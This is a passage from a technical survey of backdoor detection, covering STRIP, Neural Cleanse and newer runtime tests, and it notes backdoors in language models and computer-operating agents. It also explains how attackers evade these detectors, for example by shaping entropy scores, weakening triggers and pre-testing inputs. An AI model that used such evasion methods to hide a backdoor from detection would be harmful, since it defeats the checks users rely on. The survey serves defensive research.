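One possible explanation is that blending separates the trigger from its image less thoroughly than swapping triggers does, because each replica still contains the original picture and the matching trigger, both at reduced contrast. Another experiment in the input-aware paper supports this. Heavy smoothing cut the model's accuracy on clean images from 94.65% to 35.24%, but the attack still worked on 99.67% of triggered images. A trigger that survives that much damage to the picture could well survive blending. The AUROC of 0.528 on ImageNet shows that it doesn't always survive, and neither comparison explains the difference.

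*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020), which introduced ISSBA, reports that its triggered images had significantly higher entropies under STRIP than those of other attacks, on both ImageNet and the celebrity photographs of MS-Celeb-1M. However, it describes the score as the entropy of the average prediction. That quantity also counts disagreement between replicas, which Gao and colleagues' formula leaves out, so the test may have been different. *IBD-PSC* reports an AUROC of 0.364 on CIFAR-10 but 0.768 on ImageNet, using the official STRIP code.

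STRIP also has mixed results on triggers that are faint fixed pictures. It made no errors on Gao and colleagues' Hello Kitty trigger, but its scores in the table for the Blend attack, which works in the same way, range from 0.453 to 0.915. Differences in transparency may explain some of the gap.

*When the World Lies* (2026) found the same weakness in world models, which predict how a scene will change so that a planner can choose actions. When STRIP tested the planner's output, it detected a patch trigger perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.72 for a trigger added as a pattern to the image, because blending weakened that trigger's effect on the planner. Testing the encoder's output instead brought the AUROC back to 1.00. The trigger therefore still affected the encoder after blending, even though its effect on the chosen action was unreliable.

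*IDEA* found that, in agents that operate a computer's graphical interface, STRIP caught 93.7% of steps with a patch trigger but at most 16.9% with any other type. These figures include steps where the agent didn't follow the trigger, so some of the misses were harmless. In audio, STRIP did very well at detecting triggers that add a sound to a recording, but *STEP* reports that existing tests failed on triggers that transform the whole recording.

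*Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) adapted STRIP to semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel. The researchers computed an entropy for each pixel of 250 clean and 250 triggered images. The entropies of the clean and triggered images overlapped heavily for every attack the researchers plotted.

Blending can also activate a backdoor that the original input would not have activated. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) studied language models with a backdoor that depends on input length. To test text, STRIP mixes in other passages, which makes the input longer. The researchers set the trigger length at 90 and tested inputs of length 25 to 70. At lengths of 25 to 34, the entropies were close to those of a clean model. With longer inputs, the mixed copies activated the backdoor more reliably and entropy fell. STRIP could then reveal that the model had a backdoor, but only by giving low entropies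 to inputs that were themselves too short to activate it.

### Attackers who shape the scores

Gao and colleagues also designed an attack against their own test. They trained a CIFAR-10 model so that its predictions were as uncertain for blended triggered images as for blended clean ones. Clean and triggered images then had similar scores, so no threshold could separate them well. The trigger still worked on 99.95% of images, compared with 100% without the manipulation, and the model classified 86.61% of clean images correctly.

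Gao and colleagues reply that the defender would notice the manipulation while calibrating the test. With the manipulated model, every clean image had an entropy score above 3.0 bits, close to the ten-class maximum of 3.32, whereas the clean average for the ordinary model with the same trigger was 1.11. In a prediction with an entropy of 3.0 bits, no class can have a probability above about 35%. The scores also were not normally distributed, and Gao and colleagues saw the same abnormal pattern on GTSRB.

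This reply is convincing for the attack they tested, but the attacker doesn't need the high scores. Triggered images only have to score like clean ones, and they can do so within the usual range for clean images. Gao and colleagues also don't say how high clean scores must be before the defender should reject the model. Checking whether clean scores follow a normal distribution would be unreliable too, because the scores from their ordinary MNIST models already fitted one poorly.

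Costales, Mao and colleagues (2020) demonstrated a subtler attack in *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*. In their MNIST classifier, clean and triggered digits had nearly identical entropy distributions, which also matched the distribution from before the attack. Looking for unusually high entropies would therefore not have exposed the attack. The trigger worked on 95.16% of images, compared with 99.97% without the disguise, and clean accuracy was 97.36%, compared with 99.12%.

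This evasion tripled the model's clean error rate, from 0.88% to 2.64%. A buyer who knows how accurate digit classifiers usually are might become suspicious, but for an unfamiliar task the buyer may have no error rate to compare it with. The experiment covered one small digit classifier, so it doesn't show how much the same disguise would raise a larger model's error rate.

An attacker can also make the model less confident about triggered images, which raises their scores. *Under-confidence Backdoors Are Resilient and Stealthy Backdoors* (2022) studies attacks that give the target class a probability well below 100%. It reports that these attacks were significantly harder for STRIP to detect at a false rejection rate of 1%.

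Gao and colleagues argued that an attacker who weakens the trigger to escape detection must accept a lower success rate. *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning* (2023) tested this by limiting the strength of an attack on models that users adapt by adding a learned pattern to the image, and found that a moderate attack largely defeated STRIP.

Riaz and Yu (2026), in *Low-ASR Backdoors*, question how much the lower success rate would hinder an attacker. They weakened backdoors until the trigger worked on only a small share of images. An attacker who keeps a copy of the model can try many triggered images in private and submit only those that work. If the trigger works on 5% of images, the attacker can expect about five usable ones per hundred tried. The model's overall success rate is then a poor guide to how often the trigger works on the images the defender receives.

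Riaz and Yu found that the weakened triggers quickly lost their effect as the disturbance increased, and that the entropies of triggered images overlapped substantially with those of clean ones. This is good evidence that STRIP generally misses triggered images given to such models. But most of those images wouldn't have reached the target class even without STRIP. An attacker who tests images privately would submit the ones that do, and their triggers might survive blending better than those in the other images. Riaz and Yu don't report STRIP's error rate for that group. Such testing is easier with uploaded files than with a sticker on a road sign, where the attacker can't choose the lighting or the angle.

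### Clean images that score low

For STRIP to work, the model's predictions on clean images must also become uncertain when the images are blended, and some don't. A large, bright object on a plain background can dominate a blend much as a trigger does. Such images cause false alarms and force the threshold down, which makes it easier for triggered images to pass. *Under-confidence Backdoors Are Resilient and Stealthy Backdoors* gives an example on CIFAR-10. Triggered images had a much lower average entropy than clean ones, but quite a few clean images also had low entropies, which made the threshold so low that STRIP let many triggered images through.

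An AUROC value can hide this problem because it averages over all thresholds. In the malware experiment, STRIP had an AUROC of 0.801 against the universal backdoor, but at a false rejection rate of 3% it missed 97.0% of triggered files, no better than flagging 3% of files at random. At 15%, it still missed 33.5%.

At a false rejection rate of 10% or 15%, STRIP would block many correct answers. Suppose a classifier labels 95% of clean images correctly and withholds its answer whenever STRIP raises an alarm. If STRIP flags 10% of these images regardless of whether the classifier is right, users get correct answers for only 85.5% of clean images. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2021) points out that all such runtime tests reduce accuracy on clean inputs.

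The threshold can also become outdated when the data change but the model doesn't. One of Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models had a mean clean score of 0.97 bits, a standard deviation of 0.30 and a 1% threshold of 0.28. Suppose a new camera produces sharper pictures that are harder to disturb, and the mean falls by 0.2 bits while the spread stays the same. Under the normal approximation, STRIP would then reject about 5% of clean images. If scores rise instead, STRIP raises fewer false alarms, but it may miss triggered images whose scores also rise past the threshold.

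An operator who sees the share of flagged images rise from 1% to 5% can't tell from that alone whether the camera has changed or an attack has begun. Recalibrating on recent inputs is risky because some may contain the trigger. Suppose 40 of 2,000 recent images contain the trigger and score lower than every clean image. If the operator sets the threshold at the 20th-lowest score to flag 1% of images, STRIP will miss about half of similar attacks, because that score belongs to a triggered image. The operator needs new images known to be clean, which may be hard to get after deployment.

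### Why published results disagree

The next table shows how much STRIP catches at a fixed false-alarm rate. The figures from *TrojanZoo* (2020), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, are averages over ten backdoored models per attack. IMC is an attack that produces an especially dominant trigger.

| Source | Model | Attack | Clean inputs flagged | Triggered inputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
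| *IDEA* | Computer-operating agent | Patch | 1.1% | 93.7% |
| *Jigsaw Puzzle* | Malware classifier | Universal | 3% | 3.0% |
| *Jigsaw Puzzle* | Malware classifier | Universal | 15% | 66.5% |
| *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* | Image classifier | Poisoned training data | 10% | 81.7% |
| *TrojanZoo* | CIFAR-10 classifier | BadNets patch | 5% | 7% |
| *TrojanZoo* | CIFAR-10 classifier | IMC | 5% | 99% |

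STRIP's results for simple patches on CIFAR-10 vary widely between papers. Gao and colleagues missed none of the triggered images with their eight-layer network, but in *TrojanZoo*'s tests STRIP caught only 7% of BadNets images at a setting where random flagging would catch 5%. *TrojanZoo* attributes STRIP's success against IMC to a trigger that dominates the blended images, and by the same reasoning its BadNets patch probably didn't dominate them. *Not All Prompts Are Secure* (2024) tested STRIP on vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier. It missed almost half of triggered images from BadNets, Blend and WaNet on average, and more than 95% from the paper's own attack, a backdoor that the attacker can switch on and off.

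The choice of threshold can't explain all of this variation, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold and it varies too. For BadNets, Le and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.641 and *IBD-PSC* reports 0.931, with the same kind of network and the same dataset. The papers may have used different patches, blended the images with different weights or trained classifiers that differed in confidence. Any of these could change the scores considerably, and the papers don't test which one did. The AUROCs for warps and source-specific triggers are more consistent, all between 0.42 and 0.57 in the first table.

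Gao and colleagues consider it an advantage that STRIP needs no reference models, since a defender who could train them might not have needed to buy a model. But to estimate the false acceptance rate, the defender would have to plant a known trigger in a similar model and run STRIP on it. The estimate would still apply only to triggers that blending affects in the same way.

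## Runtime tests developed after STRIP

Runtime tests developed since STRIP still disturb an input and watch the output, but they change the disturbance, the measurement or both. These choices affect which triggers a test can detect. For example, blending weakens a faint trigger, while brightening the image can strengthen it. Encoders need different measurements because they output vectors rather than class probabilities.

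### Text and audio

Gao and colleagues extended STRIP to text and audio under the name STRIP-ViTA. Sentences can't be averaged the way images can, so the text version replaces words. For each replica, it draws a text from a held-out set and ranks that text's words by TF-IDF, a score that is high for words frequent in one text but rare in others. It then replaces 70% of the input's words, chosen at random, with the top-ranked ones. The rest works as in STRIP, with 100 replicas.

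Film reviews in the IMDB dataset have only two classes, positive and negative, so about half of the replacement texts come from the input's own class and barely change the prediction. Gao and colleagues fixed this by classifying the input first and drawing replacement words only from the opposite class. At a false rejection rate of 3%, the false acceptance rate fell from 10.3% to 2.05%.

The test treats audio much like images, adding another recording to the input. The trigger in these experiments was a sound resembling background noise, added to recordings of spoken digits. The table gives the share of triggered inputs that STRIP-ViTA missed at three false rejection rates.

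| Task and network | Missed at 1% | Missed at 3% | Missed at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, recurrent network | 7.10% | 2.05% | 0.65% |
| Consumer complaints, recurrent network | 19.6% | 3.50% | 1.30% |
| Consumer complaints, convolutional network | 6.10% | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Spoken digits, network reading the sound wave | 7.10% | 5.30% | 4.05% |
| Spoken digits, network reading a spectrogram | 7.80% | 5.45% | 4.65% |

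These rates are mostly worse than STRIP's on images, and the abstract makes them look better than they are. It gives average false acceptance rates of 1.1% for text and 3.55% for audio at a false rejection rate of 3%, but the text figure omits the recurrent network for complaints. With that network included, the three text models average 1.9%. Gao and colleagues calculated the audio figure from one network, after excluding recordings on which the trigger had failed.

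Replacing words can also delete the trigger. The triggers in the table consisted of seven or ten words at fixed positions, so on average two or three trigger words survived in each replica. A one-word trigger would survive in only 30% of replicas. Gao and colleagues found short triggers harder to detect. They attributed this to weaker attacks, since a one-word trigger worked on 69.86% of complaints and a two-word trigger on 98.09%. Deleting trigger words during replacement probably contributed too.

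Some clean complaints had extremely low entropies. At false rejection rates of 0.5% and 1%, these complaints set the threshold so low in a model with ten triggers that the test missed a large share of inputs carrying certain triggers. At a rate of 5%, it missed fewer than 3% of the inputs carrying each trigger. Gao and colleagues leave source-specific triggers as an open problem, as they did for images.

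### Brightening, corrupting and changing the model

SCALE-UP, published in 2023, multiplies an image's pixel values instead of blending the image with another picture, as STRIP does. It makes several copies with different multipliers, caps any value above the maximum brightness, and runs the model on each copy. The score is the share of copies that keep the original label, and a high share is suspicious. Unlike STRIP, SCALE-UP works on services that return only a label.

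STRIP's blending halves a faint trigger's contrast, while multiplying pixel values by three, as in SCALE-UP, triples it, so a difference of 8 brightness levels becomes 24. Multiplication also avoids covering a warp's displaced edges with a second image. SCALE-UP reports better detection than STRIP for warps and for triggers that vary with the image. But the method assumes that brightening changes the model's predictions for clean images. A white digit on a black background looks the same after multiplication, because 0 stays at 0 and 255 is already the maximum. Clean digits would therefore keep their labels and cause false alarms.

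TeCo, from the same year, applies many kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and compression, at increasing severity. For each kind, it records the severity at which the predicted label first changes, and it takes the standard deviation of these severities. If a clean image's label first changes at severities 3, 3, 4 and 3 under four kinds of corruption, the standard deviation is 0.43. A triggered image's label might first change at 1 under blur, 2 under noise and 5 under the other two, which gives a standard deviation of 1.79.

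TeCo flags images with a high standard deviation and needs only labels, with no clean data. Its reported AUROC is about 10% higher than competing tests'. The test assumes that a trigger resists some corruptions much better than others, while a clean image resists them all about equally. A trigger that survived every corruption would give a low standard deviation and go undetected, although STRIP might catch it easily.

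*IBD-PSC* changes the model rather than the image. Many image classifiers contain batch-normalisation layers, which use learned parameters to rescale the values passing through the network. The test makes several copies of the model and enlarges these parameters in more of the later layers with each copy. It then averages the probability that the copies give to the class the original model predicted. The copies tend to predict a different class for clean images, but they still predict the original class with high confidence for triggered ones.

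Because the image stays intact, a faint or warped trigger isn't damaged. *IBD-PSC* reports better average detection than STRIP, SCALE-UP and TeCo. But the defender needs the model's weights, a few clean images to decide how many layers to alter, and a network with batch normalisation, which many vision transformers lack.

### Masking an image piece by piece

*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for encoders that needs no clean images or downstream classifier. The test covers the input with more and more blank patches and tracks how the encoder's output vector, or embedding, changes.

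1. The test divides the image into a 16-by-16 grid and masks the 256 patches one at a time in random order. It uses only the first three quarters of the resulting sequence, because masking nearly everything disturbs clean images too.
2. The encoder turns every masked version into an embedding.
3. The test takes the first five embeddings and averages the cosine distances between them, which depend on the angles between the vectors. It multiplies the average by a constant to get a radius.
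4. A clustering algorithm called DBSCAN groups embeddings that have enough neighbours within that radius. If it finds more than one group, the test flags the image.

The first few masks rarely hide a small trigger, since one patch of the grid has only a 2% chance of being among the first five masked. While the trigger remains visible, it almost entirely determines the embedding, so the early embeddings are nearly identical and the radius is tiny. Once the masks cover enough of the trigger, the embedding jumps to the position determined by the rest of the image. If the early distances average 0.001 and the constant is 5, the radius is 0.005, and a jump of 0.3 splits the sequence. A clean image's embedding tends to drift in small steps from the start, which leaves a single group.

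STRIP looks for a trigger that keeps working, whereas BackdoorIDS also needs the trigger to abruptly stop working at some point. Huang and colleagues tested BackdoorIDS on four attacks, with triggers in 5% of the test images. They ran the BadCLIP attack against two versions of CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions.

| Attack | Triggered images caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
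| BadEncoder | 95.78% | 17.38% |
| DRUPE | 82.75% | 19.18% |
| BadCLIP, convolutional encoder | 93.08% | 28.38% |
| BadCLIP, transformer encoder | 95.84% | 25.76% |
| BadVision | 97.00% | 23.78% |

The detection rates are good, but few operators could tolerate so many false alarms. In the test with the transformer encoder, about 2,400 of the 2,500 triggered images and 12,200 of the 47,500 clean ones raised an alarm, so five in six alarms were false. With every flagged image counted as an error, accuracy on clean images fell from 61.39% to 46.92%. A coarser grid of 8 by 8 patches cut the share of clean images flagged from 25.76% to 6.67%, but the share of triggered images caught also fell, to 86.4%.

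As with STRIP, many of the triggered images that the test missed were harmless because the trigger had not worked on them. Against DRUPE, an attack that makes the embeddings of triggered images resemble those of clean ones, the test missed 109 of 632 triggered images. The trigger had worked on only about half of those 109, compared with 89.51% of the images the test caught.

The defender has to choose the constant that sets the radius, although Huang and colleagues describe the method as needing no prior knowledge. Based on their experiments, they used 5 for small networks trained from scratch and 50 for large pretrained ones. They also tested noisy and heavily compressed images. For the transformer version of CLIP, detection failed once the JPEG quality setting fell below 40. They didn't test an attacker who knows about the defence. Such an attacker would want the trigger's influence to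 fade gradually under masking, since the test depends on a sudden jump.

### Rebuilding the image from its representation

*DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) tests each input by reconstructing it from its representation and comparing the reconstruction with the original. If an image of a cat that contains the trigger gets the representation of an aeroplane, the reconstruction should look more like an aeroplane than a cat.

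The method freezes the suspect encoder and trains a decoder, a network that turns representations back into images. A representation leaves out most of the detail in a picture, so the decoder also sees a few patches of the original, which help it with colour and background. The decoder learns to minimise the squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. The method hides 90% of the image during training and 99% at test time, so the decoder has to rely more on the representation at test time. It flags an input if the reconstruction error exceeds 1.5 times the average error in training.

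The images used to train DeDe's decoder need no labels, and Hou and colleagues allow up to 1% of them to be poisoned. The images may also come from a different source than the encoder's training data. Against five attacks, DeDe's AUROC ranged from 0.912 to 1.0 when the decoder's training images resembled the encoder's. When the decoder was trained on the unrelated dataset STL-10, the lowest AUROC was 0.798, against BadCLIP.

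These results are harder to reproduce than they look, for two reasons. For CTRL, the faint global trigger of Li and colleagues, the researchers added noise images to the decoder's training and hid only 75% of each picture. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect wouldn't know to make those changes. Also, when the training images were similar, the percentage of triggered images flagged and the percentage of clean images flagged add up to almost exactly 100% for all five attacks. This happens when half of the test images are triggered and the threshold flags exactly half of the set, but a defender in ordinary use doesn't know what fraction to flag.

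*DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) replaces both the decoder and the comparison. It fine-tunes Stable Diffusion XL, a public model that generates pictures by removing noise step by step, to take the suspect encoder's representation in place of the usual text prompt. The model has already learned what natural images look like, so it can produce a plausible picture from a representation that contains little information about layout.

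The generated picture won't match the original pixel by pixel even when nothing is wrong. For example, a dog may face the other way. Chen and colleagues therefore pass both pictures through DINOv2, a public encoder that they assume to be clean, and treat low cosine similarity between the two outputs as suspicious. For the simplest CLIP backdoor they tested, this comparison had an AUROC of 0.997, against 0.735 for pixel differences. For CTRL, the values were 0.902 and 0.605.

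The generator transferred fairly well to unfamiliar kinds of pictures. When it was fine-tuned on everyday photographs, detection still reached an AUROC of 0.90 on chest X-rays and 0.98 on photographs of skin lesions. But the best threshold varied between datasets, so Chen and colleagues suggest estimating it from the average similarity with a linear fit, which explains 67% of the variation.

They also evaluated the test against an attacker who has full knowledge of it and makes small changes to triggered images to raise their similarity scores. The AUROC fell to 0.78, and adding random noise to the images brought it back to 0.90. The experiment used only 50 images. Chen and colleagues don't report an attack that takes the added noise into account. Such an attack might do better, so 0.90 is probably optimistic.

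### Disagreement over DeDe

Chen and colleagues reran DeDe alongside their own method and report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged images that are triggered, recall is the share of triggered images that are flagged, and the AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall. Guessing would score about 0.5 in this comparison. The AUROC and AUPRC columns below show different measures, but a detector with an AUROC near 1 on a balanced test should also have a high AUPRC.

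| Attack | DeDe in its own paper, AUROC | DeDe rerun by Chen and colleagues, AUPRC | DEFUSE, AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 0.981 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| DRUPE | 0.997 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| CTRL | 0.912 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| CLIP Backdoor | 1.0 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| BadCLIP | 0.925 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| SSLBKD | – | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| BLTO | – | 0.52 | 0.88 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to image size. They used images of 224 by 224 pixels and say that DeDe's original experiments used 64 by 64 images, which are easier to reconstruct accurately. But Hou and colleagues report 32 by 32 images for the first three attacks in the table and 224 by 224 for the two on CLIP. Image size could therefore explain the drop for BadEncoder, DRUPE and CTRL, but not the drop on CLIP Backdoor from a perfect score to little better than guessing.

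Chen and colleagues offer another explanation that doesn't depend on resolution. The visible patches may contain so much information about the original that the decoder doesn't use the representation, and so reconstructs even a triggered image accurately. They tested this on 32-by-32 traffic signs by shrinking the trigger, which leaves more of the clean picture visible. With a trigger size of 4, DeDe's AUROC fell to 0.824, although the attack still worked on 96% of images.

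Huang and colleagues also found DeDe weaker than originally reported when they used a decoder trained on STL-10. Against BadEncoder, it caught 89.01% of triggered images and flagged 18.50% of clean ones, compared with 97.2% and 2.83% in the original paper. Their test images were house numbers, unlike the animals and vehicles in STL-10, which may account for some of the false alarms. Against BadCLIP on a convolutional encoder, the rates were 70.20% and 25.26%, close to the original 72.1% and 27.9%. Against BadVision, whose trigger covers the whole image, DeDe did much worse than random flagging, catching only 7% of triggered images while flagging 29.68% of clean ones.

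Each group was promoting a rival method, but both found large drops independently, so a defender should not expect to get the original scores on new data.

DEFUSE can also perform poorly when triggered images are rare. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues used it to clean a dataset in which 1% of images were triggered, discarding up to 10% of the data. It found 92.6% of the triggered images for CLIP Backdoor, but only 43.8% for SSLBKD and 39.4% for BadEncoder. After this cleaning, BadEncoder succeeded on 87.9% of triggered images, slightly more than the 84.1% without any cleaning. When Chen and colleagues used 10,000 clean images to help train an extra classifier to recognise the poisoned ones, the share found rose to at least 99.8% for every attack they tried.

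### Comparing the encoder with trusted ones

DEFUSE uses one trusted encoder to compare pictures. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead compares representations directly. Large encoders trained separately tend to represent the same images as similar, even when their designs and training data differ. A trigger planted in one encoder shouldn't affect the others, so an image may contain a trigger if its similarity to other images differs between the suspect encoder and trusted ones.

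Different encoders produce vectors with different lengths and coordinates, so the defender can't compare them by subtraction. Instead, the defender trains a small network to detect whether a suspect vector and a set of reference vectors came from the same image. Clean images provide both matching and mismatched examples, because the defender can pair one image's suspect vector with another image's reference vectors. The training needs no labels or triggered images. The network outputs a number called an energy, which is low for matching vectors and high for mismatched ones, and the test flags images with high energy.

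For an ideal energy function, the researchers prove that

average energy of mismatched vectors − average energy of matching vectors ≥ I

where I is the mutual information between the suspect and reference representations, meaning how much one reveals about the other. The more the encoders agree on clean images, the larger the guaranteed gap. The proof assumes that a mismatched vector comes from a random other image, though. An attacker chooses the target, and a triggered picture of a wolf with the representation of a husky would presumably cause much less disagreement than one with the representation of a banana.

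A related network can repair suspicious representations, so the user gets an answer instead of an alarm. It learns to remove random noise from the suspect encoder's vectors, using the references as a guide. At test time, it moves a suspicious vector towards one that fits the references. Across seven attacks on image encoders, repair with two references cut the average attack success rate from 99.18% to 3.43%. Accuracy on triggered images rose from 0.60% to 66.49%, and clean accuracy rose slightly, to 77.47%.

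The method also assumes that the references don't respond to the same trigger. The researchers tested this by compromising different combinations of the four references. When only one was compromised, the attack success rate was 0% for three of the references but 25.7% for SigLIP2. When all four were compromised, it was 100%. Which references were compromised mattered more than how many. When every reference except SigLIP2 was compromised, the attack succeeded on only 3.9% of images, so the repair network appears to rely heavily on SigLIP2.

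*The Platonic Defense* also reports that DeDe stops attacks only by giving up most of the accuracy on clean images. This adds little to the earlier criticism of DeDe, because everyone who worked on *The Platonic Defense* also worked on DEFUSE.

Someone who already has trusted encoders might reasonably use those instead of the suspect one. Comparing them makes more sense when the suspect encoder can do something the trusted ones can't, such as process a specialised kind of image. But trusted encoders that handle those images poorly will also disagree with a clean encoder more often, so disagreement is weaker evidence of a trigger.

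## How Neural Cleanse recovers a trigger when the classes are known

Neural Cleanse, which SSL-Cleanse adapts, examines a classifier before anyone uses it, unlike the runtime tests. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the defender has the trained model, some clean images and enough computing power to run a separate search for each class.

### The search for a small mask

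Suppose you want to make a traffic-sign classifier label every picture a stop sign by applying the same change to each one. With a clean classifier, the change has to be large, because it must override the features of every other kind of sign. If the classifier has a backdoor that makes it label any picture with a certain 16-pixel square a stop sign, changing those 16 pixels is enough. Wang and colleagues describe the backdoor as a shortcut into the target class. The smallest change that moves all inputs into that class can't be larger than the attacker's trigger, as long as the trigger works on every input. The other classes have no shortcut, so they should need much larger changes.

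The defender doesn't know the target class, so Neural Cleanse treats each class in turn as a possible target. For a class t, it searches for a pattern Δ, which holds a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Together they change an image x into

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where the mask is 0, the pixel keeps its original colour, and where it is 1, the pattern replaces it. A value of 0.5 mixes the two equally. The search adjusts m and Δ to minimise, over the clean images,

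ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

Here f(x′) is the model's list of class probabilities, and ℓ is the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to class t. The cross-entropy is 0.69 when that probability is 0.5 and 0.01 when it is 0.99. The mask size |m|, also called the L1 norm, is the sum of the mask values. Replacing 12 pixels completely gives a size of 12, and so does changing 120 pixels at a strength of 0.1.

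The penalty weight λ sets how much each unit of mask size adds to the total loss. If λ is 0.01 and a mask of size 12 brings the cross-entropy down to 0.05, the total is 0.17. Enlarging the mask to 20 might lower the cross-entropy to 0.01, but the total would rise to 0.21, so the search keeps the smaller mask. If λ were 0, the search could paste a picture of the target class over the whole image, while a very large λ would make the best mask empty. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the model classified more than 99% of the clean images as class t when the recovered trigger was added.

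The search follows gradients and may stop at a mask larger than necessary. *Pick your Poison* (2023), a paper on data poisoning, reports that Neural Cleanse can get stuck this way and miss even the patch triggers it was designed to find.

### The anomaly index

After the searches, the defender has one mask size per class and needs to decide whether the smallest is suspiciously small. Neural Cleanse measures this with an anomaly index:

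index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × median deviation)

The median deviation is the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. If the sizes are normally distributed, multiplying it by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation, so the index is the number of standard deviations between a mask's size and the median. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2, and it calls the model backdoored if it flags at least one class.

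Suppose the searches on a ten-class model give mask sizes of 60, 62, 58, 65, 55, 61, 63, 59, 64 and 12. The median is 60.5. The distances from it, in order of size, are 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5, 2.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 48.5, and their median is 2.5. The index of the smallest mask is therefore

48.5 / (1.4826 × 2.5) ≈ 13.1

and Neural Cleanse flags the model. An ordinary mean and standard deviation would give a much weaker signal. The small mask would pull the mean down to 55.9 and push the standard deviation up to 14.9, leaving it only 2.9 standard deviations from the mean.

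Now suppose the attacker used a larger trigger, so the last mask has a size of 54 instead of 12. The median and the median deviation stay the same, but the index falls to 6.5 / 3.71, or about 1.75. The model passes the test, although the backdoor may work just as well. In this example, any mask larger than about 53 escapes detection.

Wang and colleagues overstate the evidence when they interpret an index above 2 as a more than 95% probability that the class is an outlier. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the mean, and Neural Cleanse tests every class. If the mask sizes of a clean model were independent and normally distributed, at least one class would cross the threshold in about 21% of ten-class models and 63% of models with 43 classes. These figures are a rough guide, because real mask sizes can't be negative and may be skewed.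 But *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021), which tested Neural Cleanse on ordinary and compressed models, also found that the threshold of 2 sometimes produced very high false positive rates.

Gao and colleagues object to using one threshold for all models because, they argue, the best threshold varies and finding it requires clean and backdoored reference models. Wang and colleagues didn't use reference models to set their threshold of 2, but a defender would need some to measure its false alarm rate on a new kind of network.

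### The original experiments

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored classifiers and a clean version of each. They made four of the backdoored models with BadNets, using a white square that covered about 1% of the image. The other two were face-recognition models from the researchers behind the Trojan Attack, with triggers that covered 7% of the image. All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and all the clean ones were below 2.

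The table gives the mask sizes of the attacker's trigger and the recovered trigger. The last two columns show how often the attacker's trigger worked before and after Wang and colleagues used the recovered trigger to repair the model.

| Model | Classes | Attacker's trigger | Recovered trigger | Success before repair | Success after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10 | 16 | 12.0 | 99.90% | 0.57% |
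| GTSRB traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 14.7 | 97.40% | 0.14% |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 | 97.20% | 6.70% |
| PubFig faces | 65 | 576 | 171.1 | 97.03% | 6.09% |
| Trojan Square, faces | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 | 99.90% | 3.70% |
| Trojan Watermark, faces | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 | 97.60% | 0.00% |

In the four BadNets models, the recovered trigger appeared in the same place as the attacker's and looked roughly similar. In the two Trojan Attack models, it appeared elsewhere and was far smaller than the attacker's. This is consistent with the objective, which favors any small change that makes the model predict the target class, whether or not it resembles the attacker's trigger.

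Wang and colleagues repaired each model by training it briefly on clean images, after adding the recovered trigger to 20% of them and keeping the correct labels. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. In the BadNets models, training on clean images alone left the attack's success rate above 93%, so the repair depended on the recovered trigger. They also tried removing the neurons that responded most strongly to the recovered trigger. In the Trojan Square model, this cut the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the attacker's own trigger still worked on 87.3% of images. A defender who tests a repair only with the recovered trigger could therefore badly overestimate how well it worked.

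The method identified the target class in every backdoored model, but it also flagged 23 other classes in YouTube Face and one in Trojan Square. Wang and colleagues don't consider this a problem because those classes were easier to reach, and repairing them lowered accuracy by less than 1%. A false alarm would matter more in a clean model, because a buyer might reject the model. *Pick your Poison* shows how this can happen on CIFAR-10, where the trigger recovered for the class "airplane" looked like an aeroplane. A picture of an aeroplane can make a model predict "airplane" even if the model has no backdoor.

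Six pairs of models are also too few to estimate error rates. In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) tested four larger networks on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, training a clean and a backdoored model for each of the eight combinations. The triggers were simple patches covering about 3.5% of the image. Neural Cleanse told the two models apart in only one case, flagged both in two cases and passed both in the other five. The backdoors worked on more than 99% of triggered images, so weak attacks don't explain the failures. The researchers suggest that the more abstract features of deep networks make the search harder. Even so, they judged Neural Cleanse the most robust of the three model-inspection methods they examined.

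They also proved that the index can never detect a backdoor in a classifier with only two classes, such as a spam filter or many medical tests. The median of two mask sizes lies halfway between them, so both are the same distance from it. That distance is also the median deviation, so the index is always 1 / 1.4826, or about 0.67.

### Large triggers, many target classes and long searches

Wang and colleagues measured how large a trigger could get before Neural Cleanse missed it. On GTSRB, they enlarged a white square from 4 by 4 pixels to 16 by 16, a quarter of the image. Once the square grew beyond 14 by 14, the recovered mask was no longer unusually small. The limit was 18% of the image on MNIST and 39% on YouTube Face. They attribute the difference to the number of classes. A model with more classes tends to need larger changes to make it assign every input to one class, so a larger trigger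 can still be small compared with the changes needed for the other classes.

An inconspicuous trigger can have a large mask. An opaque 4-by-4-pixel square has a mask size of 16, but a pattern covering a whole 32-by-32 image at a strength of 0.1 has a mask size of 102. Neural Cleanse is therefore poorly suited to faint global triggers, and recent attacks of that kind, such as *Checkerboard* (2026), still score well below the threshold.

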